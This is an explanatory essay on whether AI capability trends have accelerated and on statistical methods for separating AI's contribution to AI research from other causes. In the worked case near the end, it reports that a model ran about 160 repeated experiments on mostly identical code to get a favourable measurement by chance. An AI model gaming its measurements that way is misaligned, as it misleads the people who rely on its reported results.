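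The refits all draw on the same pool of benchmarks, so if the whole pool favours the skills that Anthropic trains for, every refit will too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, raises this possibility, because a company may optimise more heavily for its own internal benchmarks. The subsets also overlap, since each contains 80% of the pool. For a plain average, results from such subsets vary only about half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. The AECI isn't a plain average, so the factor will differ, but intervals made this way are probably too narrow unless widened.

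Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reports that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable. It still names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty.

Anthropic's other check addresses the problem that a new model always sits at the poorly measured end of the scale. If that made new models look better than they were, each one would look like a break in the trend at release, then fall back into line as harder benchmarks arrived. To test for this, Anthropic refitted the index as of each earlier release date using only the data available at the time, which forecasters call a walk-forward analysis. It gives no figures for the result. With eight earlier frontier models, there may be only about five dates with enough data to fit two lines. Even if all five had looked normal, the method could still be unreliable, because a method that raised false alarms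 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of raising none across five dates.

### How often a straight trend looks bent

Ho and colleagues measured the rate of false alarms directly by simulating AI models whose true capability they controlled. They generated benchmark scores from these models and ran a detection method like Anthropic's on the scores. When the rate of improvement doubled across all the simulated models, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. Detection time depended mainly on noise. Raising the noise from half to four times its normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

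The researchers then simulated trends with no acceleration. The method falsely detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data.

If we assume the method also catches 90% of real doublings, an alarm raises the probability of a real doubling from a starting value of 10% to only 21%. This is about the same as in the earlier example with a 40% chance of a false bend, but here noise alone causes the false alarms, without any change in hiring, compute or human ideas.

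Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. When they applied it to real models from across the industry, they found a break in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year. The ratio of the two rates is 1.95, just under their threshold of 2.

Climate scientists have the same problem with global temperatures. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, fits a line to annual temperatures since 1970 and lets the slope change in whichever year fits best. That year is 2012, with warming of 0.18°C per decade before it and 0.35°C after. Hausfather agrees that warming has sped up but objects to a recent paper by Jin and Pu, whose test would also find a significant acceleration in many simulated worlds that have none. Searching for the best breakpoint is risky because each year tried is another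 chance to mistake noise for a bend.

Errors that persist from one observation to the next cause more false alarms. Several warm years in a row can look like a new trend when they share one temporary cause. Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, argues that an earlier analysis by Foster and Rahmstorf may have found false breaks because it didn't properly account for this persistence. He repeated the work with the Quandt likelihood ratio test, which checks each possible break date and uses a stricter threshold to account for the number of dates checked. He still found that the rate of warming had doubled since about 2013 or 2014, in data from which others had already removed natural variability.

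Persistent errors are likely in AI too, because a company's successive models often share training methods and are often tested on the same benchmarks. There is also far less data. Hausfather has more than fifty annual temperatures, while Anthropic had nine frontier models, including Mythos Preview.

### One jump or a lasting change?

If the jump at Mythos Preview was a level shift, later frontier models should follow a line parallel to the old one, about 5.8 points higher. If the slope doubled, they should rise further and further above that line. The difference matters a great deal to a company with a threshold on a sustained doubling, but the two look the same when the jump first appears.

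How long the two lines take to separate depends on the error in each score. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's error bars as "quite large", and this example assumes a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points for each model's score. The parallel line climbs 13.6 points a year and the line with double the slope climbs 27.2, so the gap between them grows by about 1.1 points a month.

If the analyst compares Mythos Preview with one later model, both scores may contain errors, and the interval on the difference is about plus or minus 7.1 points. If the slope doubled, the later model would be that far above the parallel line after about six months. The analyst would then have only a 50% chance of ruling out the parallel line, because errors may make the later model look worse than it is. An 80% chance would take about nine months, or about eighteen if the slope rose by only 50%.

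Adding models between the first and last helps only a little. With a new frontier model every two months and a line fitted through all of them, it takes eight months instead of nine to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change, because the slope depends mostly on the models at the two ends.

Detection was faster than this in simulations by Ho and colleagues, partly because their method raised an alarm whenever the estimated ratio passed the threshold, without accounting for the estimate's uncertainty. Raising alarms sooner produces more false ones, but waiting for more data also has drawbacks.

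All of these times assume that the errors in different models' scores are independent, but many errors are common to several models, which can help or hurt. If the choice of benchmarks inflates every recent Claude model's score by 3 points, that error cancels when the analyst compares two of them. If three quarters of the error variance is common to both models, the six months above shrink to three. For the same reason, it makes sense to calculate the slope ratio separately within each refit, where every model's score comes from the same benchmarks.

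Other common errors grow toward the top of the scale and do not cancel. If the index overstates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, it stretches the top of the scale, and each new model appears to gain more than it did. A stretch of 25% would make a true ratio of 1.5 look like 1.88. Adding models doesn't average this error away, because each new one scores higher on the stretched part.

### Anthropic changes its reading

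In June, Anthropic described the next Mythos model, Mythos 5, as on the expected trendline of improvement, which could mean the old line or one parallel to it. On 9 November, it released Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes its system card, which describes the trend as "better modeled by a change of slope than the one-time jump" of earlier reports. The release came seven months after Mythos Preview, about when the calculation above suggests we could expect an answer.

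The new estimate of the slope ratio was 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. If there had only been a jump, the ratio should have drifted down as later models settled on the parallel line. By then, about a year after the breakpoint, it would have been between 1.4 and 1.6, depending on how the fitted line weights the models in between. The higher estimate is decent evidence that the slope changed, although it is weaker evidence if the top of the scale is stretched.

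It is less clear whether the slope doubled. In 32 of the 100 refits the ratio was 2 or more, and thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore can't rule out a doubling. That seems right as a statement about the slope. But it doesn't mean the probability of a doubling is 32%, because the refits only show how the ratio varies with the choice of benchmarks from Anthropic's pool. thezvi also suspects that the scores are more accurate than the official error bars imply. He may be right about noise in individual scores, but any error common to the whole pool would remain.

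Anthropic's unreleased models were important to the change of view. They also gave METR more data points for its estimate that the pace had roughly doubled since October 2025 (the interval is about 1.3 to 3 times). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos. He thinks that argument fails when the internal models are included.

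The trend could also combine a jump with a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. That would be a real and lasting acceleration, but well short of a doubling. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and differ from them by less than 2 points, and suspects that each internal model and its public counterpart are versions of the same underlying model. If so, the internal models add little independent information about the trend, because whatever made one version score high or low probably affected the other.

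### Letting the curves compete

Fitting two lines and dividing their slopes assumes that the trend consists of two lines. A curve that steepens gradually would also give a ratio above 1, but the fitted breakpoint would not mark an abrupt change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) instead compared eight shapes. They included a single straight line, a line with at most one break, and separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) and other models. The rest curved upward to varying degrees, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

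A flexible curve will usually fit past data better than a straight line, even if its extra bends only fit noise. Epoch therefore tested each curve on data not used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the models released up to a certain date, used it to predict later ones, and recorded the error. Then it added the next release and repeated the process. Epoch chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff date.

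It did this for four measures:

- the ECI;
- METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if a given model succeeds at it half the time (Epoch used the logarithm);
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks; and
- an index built from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code for unusual problems.

It also prepared the data in four ways. One interpolated daily values between record-setting models, because a period with more frequent releases can otherwise look like one of faster progress.

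The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the three measures, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact rate.

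The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it looks because the measures overlap. Ho and colleagues also used FrontierMath and two other tests from the mathematics index, and many of the same AI models appear in all three measures. The separate lines also had an advantage, since someone who knows which models are reasoning models already knows roughly where to look for the break. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have had that information.

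WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, which makes these fields well suited to training. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis might have missed a real acceleration.

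The answer also depends on which companies' models are on the graph. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's pace did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, and this is visible in Epoch's public index. Each company sped up once, so the industry as a whole did not double its pace twice. An analyst who followed only the best model from any company would date the change to 2024 and could miss Anthropic's. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may be the training methods behind reasoning models taking effect later than they did at OpenAI, which would produce the same bend in the graph as help from AI.

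## Removing the effect of other causes

To separate the effect of AI help from the effect of better training methods, an analyst needs to compare against a case in which only one of the two was present.

Suppose a company has two research teams. In January, it gives AI tools to team A but not to team B. That spring, it also buys more computers for the whole company. By July, team A has gone from finishing 10 experiments a month to 16, and team B has gone from 10 to 13.

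### Comparison groups

Team A gained 6 experiments a month, but team B gained 3 without any AI. Difference-in-differences subtracts team B's change from team A's:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = (16 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 3

The teams don't have to be alike. If team A has always had better staff, that raises its output both before and after January, so it cancels out. But the method assumes that without the tools, team A would have gained as much as team B. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check it directly, but violations often show up in data from earlier months. Suppose that in the half-year before January, team A rose from 8 to 10 experiments and team B from 9 to 10. Team A was already gaining one more experiment per half-year than team B. If that had continued, team A would have reached 14 without AI, and the effect would be 2 instead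 of 3.

Even if the two teams' histories matched, something else that happened to team A in January, such as two good hires, could explain the difference. With only two teams, it is also hard to tell how much of the difference is luck. If a team's output typically drifts by 2 in half a year by chance, the difference between two teams drifts by about 2.8, almost as much as the estimated effect.

The answer can also depend on whether the analyst subtracts or divides. If team B were twice as large and had gone from 20 to 26, subtraction would give 6 − 6 = 0, while division would give 1.6 ÷ 1.3 = 1.23, a gain of 23%. She has to decide whether the new computers add the same number of experiments to each team's total or multiply each total by the same factor.

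Sometimes the tools affect the comparison group too. If team B's staff borrowed the AI tools, and this produced one of the three experiments team B gained, the true effect is 4. If team A's extra experiments used up computer time and kept team B from running one experiment, the true effect is 2. Borrowing is a common problem in AI studies, which is why Demirer and colleagues took their comparison developers from the previous year.

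In studies of AI tools, people rarely all start using the tools on the same date. Suppose team A already has the tools and is still learning to use them when team B gets them in July. By December, team B has gained 3 and team A has gained another 2, and nothing else has changed. An analyst who uses team A as the comparison subtracts its gain and reports an effect of 1 instead of 3. The two stricter methods that He and colleagues tried avoid this problem by comparing adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet. But that group shrinks as the tools spread, and the people left in it may be unusual.

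Choosing a comparison group that faces the same outside events helps to remove their effect. *Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies* (Knox, Lucas and Cho, 2022) describes how Martin and McCrain studied American television stations that the conservative company Sinclair bought. They compared these stations with others in the same local markets, which had much the same news to cover.

### Synthetic controls

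When no single group resembles the one with the tools, the analyst can blend several. Suppose the company has two more teams without AI, C and D:

| | July before | October | January | July after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (tools from January) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| Team C | 6 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Team D | 10 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Half C, half D | 8 | 9 | 10 | 14 |

Neither team C nor team D matches team A's earlier record, but their average does. This average is a synthetic control. In general:

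effect = A's output − (*w*₁ × first team's output + *w*₂ × second team's output + …)

The weights *w* are zero or more, add up to 1, and give the closest match to A's output before the tools arrived. Here the effect is 16 − 14 = 2.

The method assumes that a blend that tracked team A before January would have kept tracking it. If the blend fits the earlier months badly, the analyst has no reason to trust it afterwards. A good fit over many months is better evidence than a good fit over three, which could easily happen by chance. The analyst can also apply the method to each of the other teams as if it had received the tools, and see how large a false effect appears. With only teams B, C and D for comparison, team A's effect could be the largest of the four by chance a quarter of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 teams without AI.

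To study one AI company this way, the analyst would have to compare it with an average of its rivals. The rivals use AI too, so the comparison would show at most the effect of using more AI than they do. If the company is ahead of all its rivals, no average of them can match its level of capability, though an average might match its rate of improvement.

### Natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event changes who uses AI, and the analyst can use the event in place of a trial. Suppose the AI service fails on a few days in August. Some of team A's staff switch to another provider, so the team's AI use falls by half. On those days it works at a rate of 14.5 experiments a month instead of 16. Dividing the change in output by the change in use gives the effect of full use:

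effect = (14.5 − 16) ÷ (0.5 − 1) = 3

Statisticians call the outage an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that affects the outcome only through the treatment. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) discusses this method alongside randomised trials, in which the researcher assigns the treatment at random so that it doesn't depend on the confounder.

Outages might not meet this condition. A fault that stops the AI may also stop the computers that run the experiments. Services may also fail more often when demand is high, which could be when team A is busiest. Team B provides a check because it has no AI. If its output also falls on outage days, the outage is affecting something besides AI use.

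Staff can also put off the work they would do with AI until the service returns. Output then dips on the day of the outage and rises above normal afterwards, so the analyst should include the following days. Even then, she has measured only the effect of suddenly losing a familiar tool. People who had never had the tool might have kept up skills or hired colleagues, which would partly make up for not having it.

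Staggered releases work in a similar way. If the company gives teams access in alphabetical order by name, the order is unrelated to how their research is going. If teams get access when they ask for it, the eager ones get it first. A public release reaches everybody at once, so the only possible comparison is between before and after.

Analysts can test that comparison on a date when nothing happened. He and colleagues did this with a fake model release, which appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Economists and political scientists call this a placebo test. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* defines it as a search for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold. By that standard, the release dates were not enough to isolate the effects of the releases.

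Natural experiments work best for outcomes near the start of the causal chain, because most are brief and later outcomes respond slowly. A one-day outage can change how many experiments a team finishes that week, but it won't visibly change the pace of progress across a year's releases.

### Negative controls

Suppose team A also got an energetic new leader in January, who might have raised its output without any help from AI. The analyst can check this by looking at an outcome that the leader would affect but the tools could not. The company also runs some experiments on secure machines where it bans AI tools, and it counts these separately. Team A's secure experiments rise from 5 to 6 a month, while team B's stay at 5. The tools can't explain this rise, so something else is increasing team A's output.

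The secure experiments are a negative control outcome. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, popularized the term in epidemiology. They borrowed the idea from laboratory scientists, who repeat an experiment without its key ingredient to see whether the result still appears. A negative control outcome is valid if the treatment doesn't affect it but the sources of bias that affect the main outcome do.

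Finding a bias this way is easier than removing it. If the new leader adds the same number of experiments everywhere, the estimated effect of the tools falls from 3 to 2. If she adds the same proportion everywhere, 20%, team A would have reached 13 × 1.2 = 15.6 without AI, which leaves an effect of 0.4. The secure experiments alone don't show which assumption is right. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result.

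The tools might also affect the control indirectly. If AI saves team A time on ordinary experiments, its staff may spend that time on the secure machines, and a real benefit of AI would look like bias. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* also warns that a null result can come from two biases that cancel, so it doesn't prove that there is no confounding.

Differences in record-keeping need another kind of control. Suppose the AI tools log every experiment automatically, while team B's staff sometimes forget. Team A's count would then rise even if it ran no more experiments. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* explains that a control for this problem must share the causes that affect whether the outcome is detected. The secure experiments would not help if staff log them by hand. The analyst would need something that the new software also logs but that AI can't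 increase, such as scheduled maintenance runs.

An analyst can also check for bias by swapping the treatment instead of the outcome, as Demirer and colleagues did with a paid GitHub plan and Docker. Output rose 23% among Docker adopters, but some of that rise may not be bias, because Docker itself might have raised output.

With many negative controls, an analyst can measure how far a method usually goes wrong. Bots and colleagues describe an approach by Schuemie and colleagues, who used 37 controls in one case and 67 in another. Suppose the analyst finds 20 outcomes that the tools can't affect, and the method still gives them an average "effect" of 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Her estimate for experiments is 3, with a standard error of 1. The p-value is about 0.003 if she tests that estimate against zero, but about 0.16 if she tests it against the errors that the method makes on the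 controls. The second calculation assumes that the bias in the main estimate comes from the same bell-shaped distribution as the biases in the controls.

### Following the effect through the steps

If AI raised team A's output, it must have done so through some intermediate change. The difference-in-differences estimate is that team A would have finished 13 experiments a month without AI, and it finished 16 with AI. If the team worked the same hours, each experiment must have taken 13 ÷ 16 = 81% of the time it would have taken without AI, a saving of 19%.

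Suppose staff would have spent 30% of that time writing code, and the tools only write code. To save 19% of the total, AI would have to cut coding time by more than 60%. The team's records show a 30% cut in coding time, which saves 9% of the total and raises output to 13 ÷ 0.91 = 14.3 experiments. This explains 1.3 of the extra 3 experiments, and the analyst still has to explain the other 1.7. The AI may be helping in ways she hasn't recorded, such as spotting bad ideas early, or another cause may be at work.

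The order of events can also rule out a cause. If output rose in February and coding time didn't fall until April, faster coding can't explain the first two months of the increase. Interviews can help fill in what the records leave out.

This method assumes that nothing unmeasured affects more than one of the tools, the coding time and the output. The difficulty of the problem could violate this assumption, because a team working on an easy problem will write its code quickly and finish more experiments, even if the faster coding doesn't cause the extra experiments. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) discusses the same issue in research on preterm birth, where exposure to violence and racism may be a confounder that epidemiological records leave out. It uses other variables in the records as proxies for what is missing.

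### When the confounder has only a proxy

*An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui, 2020) argues that researchers can only hope their measurements are proxies for the real sources of confounding. Most studies adjust for these measurements as if they were the confounders themselves.

Suppose the invented company now has a hundred teams and gives AI tools to half of them, favouring those with promising research topics. Promising topics also lead to more finished experiments. Teams with the tools finish 5 more experiments a month than teams without, but only 3 of those are due to the tools and the other 2 are due to the topics.

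The analyst can't observe how promising a topic is, so she adjusts for a manager's rating of it. If all the relationships are straight lines:

bias left after adjusting = original bias × (1 − *λ*)

Here *λ* is the rating's reliability, the share of the variation in ratings, among teams with the same access to AI, that comes from the topics themselves. If half the variation is noise, *λ* is 0.5, and adjusting brings the estimate down from 5 to 4. Adding more teams doesn't correct this estimate and only makes the analyst more certain of the wrong number. Averaging four equally good and independent ratings raises *λ* to 0.8 and brings the estimate to 3.4, which is closer but still too high.

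The blog post *On the Hazards of Proxies I* shows this with a simulation in which the true effect is 1 and the raw difference between the groups is about 2.4. Adjusting for an exact measure of the confounder gives an estimate of 1, but adding noise to the measure moves the estimate back towards 2.4. By the formula above, noise with the same spread as the confounder would leave the estimate at 1.8 or 1.9, so adjusting would remove well under half of the bias.

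Partial adjustment usually helps, but not always. When a confounder has only two levels and is measured by a yes-or-no proxy, adjusting for the proxy generally reduces the bias. With more levels, that conclusion needs further assumptions.

### What two proxies can recover

A second proxy can sometimes remove the rest of the bias. Suppose an outside reviewer has also scored each topic, from the written proposal alone. The analyst fits two straight-line equations:

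experiments = *α*₀ + *α*₁ × manager's rating + *α*₂ × tools

reviewer's score = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × manager's rating + *β*₂ × tools

With suitable numbers for the hundred teams, she gets *α*₁ = 1, *α*₂ = 4, *β*₁ = 0.5 and *β*₂ = 0.5. The *α*₂ of 4 is the partly adjusted estimate from before. The *β*₂ of 0.5 means that, among teams with the same manager's rating, the reviewer scores those with AI tools half a point higher. This gap must come from differences between topics that the manager's rating doesn't reflect. The tools can't have caused it, because the reviewer saw only the proposals.

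She then converts this half-point into experiments. One extra point from the manager goes with 1 more experiment and 0.5 more points from the reviewer, so each reviewer's point is worth 2 experiments. The half-point is worth 1, and subtracting it from 4 gives the true effect:

effect = *α*₂ − *α*₁ × *β*₂ ÷ *β*₁ = 4 − 1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, give this formula along with a version that doesn't need straight lines. The conditions, put in terms of the example, are:

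- The reviewer's score depends on the topic, and once the topic is fixed it has no connection with the manager's rating or the tools.
- The manager's rating has no connection with the number of experiments once the topic and the tools are fixed.
- Both proxies carry enough information about the topic. If topics come in five grades, a yes-or-no rating is too coarse.

The version without straight lines changes the mix of teams. Suppose the reviewer likes 50% of all topics in the company. Among teams with the tools, he likes 70% of the topics that the manager rated high and 45% of those she rated low. He would therefore like 50% of the topics in a mixture of 20% teams with high-rated topics and 80% teams with low-rated ones. If every topic is either good or bad, that mixture has the same share of good topics as the whole company. The analyst averages the output of teams with the tools in those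 proportions, does the same with a new mixture for teams without them, and compares the two averages.

The earlier paper *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference* (Kuroki and Pearl, 2014) first works out a proxy's error rates, such as how often the reviewer misjudges a topic. Unless the data follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, this requires the reviewer's score to be unrelated to the team's output once the topic is fixed. Miao and colleagues don't need the error rates, so their method still works when a flattering review encourages a team and directly raises its output.

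The other conditions are easy to break. If the manager reads the reviewer's score before giving her own, the two proxies share errors. If she gives extra computers to the teams she rates highly, her rating affects output directly. A third proxy would let the analyst repeat the calculation with different pairs. If the answers disagree, at least one proxy violates a condition. The answers could still agree and be wrong if all three proxies share a flaw.

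The formula also divides by *β*₁, so it is unstable when the proxies are weak. When *β*₁ is 0.5, an error of 0.05 in *β*₁ shifts the estimate only slightly, to somewhere between 2.9 and 3.1. If the reviewer barely understood the topics, so that *β*₁ and *β*₂ were both 0.1, the same error could put the estimate anywhere from 2 to 3.3.

Miao and colleagues can sometimes use a single suitable proxy to test whether there is any effect, without estimating its size. If each topic is either good or bad, this test would need at least three levels of access to AI. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) also uses one proxy, and assumes it is independent of both the treatment and the outcome once the confounder is known.

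### Working out the direction of the bias

Knox and colleagues doubt that most researchers can recover the size of an effect when they have only a proxy for the confounder, a task they describe as extremely difficult. They note that the inventors of the two-proxy methods report poor results in small samples and numerical instability. They suggest asking instead whether the effect is positive or negative, which requires weaker assumptions.

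This depends on the direction of the confounding. The invented company gave its tools to teams with promising topics, so the confounding is positive, and the topics alone could explain a positive gap between the groups. If the teams with tools had still finished fewer experiments, the tools must have done harm. If the company had given the tools to struggling teams, the confounding would be negative, and a positive gap would mean that the tools helped by more than the size of the gap. Both conclusions hold whether or not the analyst adjusts for the manager's rating.

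Imperfect measures of the treatment cause different problems. An analyst who can't see how much a team uses AI might count its licences for AI tools. Random error in this count usually makes AI's effect on output look smaller. If licences and output still rise together after she adjusts for the confounders, that is evidence of a positive effect. If they don't, the tools may be useless or licences may be a poor measure of use. Counting the lines of AI-written code in finished experiments would be worse, because teams that finish more experiments would have more of those lines. The outcome would then affect the measure of the treatment.

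The outcome may also need a proxy. If the proxy's errors average zero under every treatment, they add noise to the estimated effect but don't bias it. If the treatment changes the proxy directly, the estimate can be badly wrong. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical programme that improves patients' health while raising the cost of their care. A model trained to use cost as a proxy for poor health would treat those patients as sicker.

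Even a proxy that rises with the true outcome can show an effect in the wrong direction. Suppose that without AI half the teams finish 5 experiments and half finish 16, while with AI every team finishes 13. The average rises from 10.5 to 13, but an analyst who measures only the share of teams that finish at least 15 would see it fall from half to none. Knox and colleagues therefore require the treatment to raise, or at least not lower, the whole range of outcomes, from the worst teams to the best, rather than only the average.

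### How strong would a rival cause have to be?

When an analyst can't remove a confounder, she can still calculate how strong it would need to be to explain her result. In the invented company, 60% of teams with AI tools finish their projects on schedule, compared with 30% of teams without. The risk ratio is 60 ÷ 30 = 2. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a measure called the E-value:

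E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2 + √2 = 3.41

Suppose promising topics are the rival cause. They could explain the whole result, even if the tools do nothing, if they were 3.41 times as common among teams with the tools and also made a team 3.41 times as likely to finish on schedule. If both ratios were below 3.41, promising topics could not explain the whole result. One ratio can be lower if the other is higher. For example, if one were 2.5, the other would have to be at least 6.

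The most that a confounder can inflate a risk ratio is:

*B* = (*a* × *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

Here *a* and *b* are the confounder's two ratios. If promising topics are twice as common among teams with the tools and make finishing on schedule three times as likely, *B* is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. The true risk ratio is then at least 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33.

VanderWeele and Ding give a medical example with an effect of the same size. The odds of ovarian cancer were half as high among women who breastfed for 6 to 12 months as among those who did not. For a ratio below 1, the formula uses the inverse, which is 2 here, so the E-value is again 3.4. They call the estimate moderately robust. But the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 0.8, and the limit closer to no effect, 0.8, has an E-value of only 1.8.

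An E-value of 3.41 is only a guide to how strong a confounder to look for. It is not a probability, and no threshold makes a result safe. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming the likely confounders and comparing the E-value with associations already measured. The analyst also has to put the right ratio into the formula. The two groups' odds of finishing on schedule differ by a factor of 3.5, which would give an E-value of 6.5. For common outcomes, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking the square root of the odds ratio first, which here gives a ratio of about 1.9.

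The formula also works for ratios of average counts, so it applies to the GitHub data of Demirer and colleagues. With all three kinds of tool, commits were 2.8 times what they would otherwise have been, which gives an E-value of 5.0. Releases were 1.3 times as many, which gives an E-value of 1.9. The 23% rise among Docker adopters is a guide to how much bias is realistic. If all of that rise were bias, and the same bias affected these estimates, the effect on commits would fall from 2.8 to about 2.3 and the effect on releases from 1.3 to 1.06. That would remove most of the gain in releases but still leave a large gain in commits.

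### One company with one short record

An E-value calculated from Anthropic's slope ratio of 1.88 would be meaningless, because an E-value describes how a confounder differs between groups of people or teams, and here there is only one company.

A cruder calculation can still estimate AI's contribution. Suppose a company's pace of progress has doubled, and that hiring, better software and more computers would each have raised it by 15% without AI. Together they multiply the pace by 1.15³ = 1.52, which leaves a factor of 1.32 for AI. If each had raised it by 26%, the three together would explain the whole doubling, even though none of them is large on its own.

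An analyst can estimate the separate contributions of headcount, computing power and AI use from the company's record only if these factors vary separately, and in a growing AI company they mostly rise together. If headcount and computing power account for 95% of the variation in AI use, she needs 20 times as much data to measure AI's effect as precisely as she could if AI use were unrelated to the other two. Anthropic had only nine frontier models when it first reported its bend.

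Looking inside the company provides more data, because teams and tasks differ in how much they use AI. But it changes what the analyst is measuring, because it excludes gains that teams share. Suppose team A uses its AI tools to find a better way of training models, and team B adopts it. Part of team B's gain comes from AI, but difference-in-differences subtracts it, along with any other gain that AI gives every team at once. These shared gains are an important part of AI-attributable acceleration, since every team works with the next model.

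For the company as a whole, analysts can rule out other causes one at a time, as METR's researchers did with growth in training compute. Each cause needs its own evidence, and analysts will credit AI with the effects of any causes they overlook.

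## Worked case: how much AI speeds up AI research

When its capability trend bent upward at Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to work out how much of the bend to credit to AI. Anthropic concluded in April that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, and it gave four reasons:

- In interviews, the people behind the gains said they had made the key advances without significant help from AI.
- Any AI help that went into building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend can't show what Mythos Preview itself contributes.
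- Staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from the new model, but individual productivity doesn't convert one-for-one into progress.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions shrank when the company looked into them.

Only the interviews bear directly on what caused the bend. The productivity survey and the early claims concern work that staff did with Mythos Preview, after the bend. They help to answer instead whether the new model would double the pace from then on.

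### What the interviews can establish

Researchers usually know where their good ideas came from, so asking them is a sensible way to trace a cause. They are less likely to notice help spread thinly over the work. A researcher who thought of a new training method herself may have tested it in three weeks instead of six because a model wrote the code. The interviews also covered only the gains that Anthropic could identify, and the company doesn't say how much of the jump those gains explain.

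Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic withheld the details of the advances because they are sensitive, and it describes the interviews as its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. It gave external reviewers more detail. METR and Epoch AI tested the model before release, but Anthropic doesn't report that either confirmed what the interviewees said. METR later got much better access, but mostly to study a later period.

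### Earlier models and shrinking claims

The argument about earlier models is correct but limited, and it isn't very reassuring. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objects that if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. Redwood calls this a minor to moderate issue. The timing can show that Mythos Preview didn't cause the bend, but it can't show how much the model will speed up research in the future.

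The claims that shrank on inspection are weak evidence too. Anthropic found that in some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. In other cases, it became less clear who deserved credit once staff had the full timeline. But the company followed up claims that the model had done something important, which it admits creates some selection bias, and did not look for contributions that staff had underrated. Claims of human breakthroughs probably shrink on inspection as well, and checking a few of them in the same way would have provided a negative control.

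An impressive contribution can still barely affect overall progress. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes an example from Google DeepMind, whose AlphaEvolve system sped up an important part of the Gemini models' software by 23%, which cut training time by 1%.

Anthropic's main reason for thinking that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold was that staff had used the model heavily in their everyday work and it didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. This reason isn't among the four. In one example, the model finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a favourable measurement by chance. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer reached the verdict by judgement, and Anthropic concedes that the basis for it is hard to show to others.

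An outside test produced a more favourable result. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. They also warned that the task was unusually easy to check, which makes it easier to automate than most research.

### Chance, catching up, compute and skill

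Ruling out AI help is easier if something else explains the bend. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several possible explanations. The score might be a fluke, since it was a single data point. Anthropic might have been catching up after trailing its rivals. It might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for this one training run, which would bring later gains forward without changing the long-run pace. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Or the model might have learned general agentic skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that let it handle much longer tasks.

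Todd thought chance, catching up and compute were the most plausible explanations. Chance now looks much less likely, because by November a lasting change in slope fitted Anthropic's scores better than a single jump. That also counts against one large training run as the explanation. METR's researchers were also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the later acceleration.

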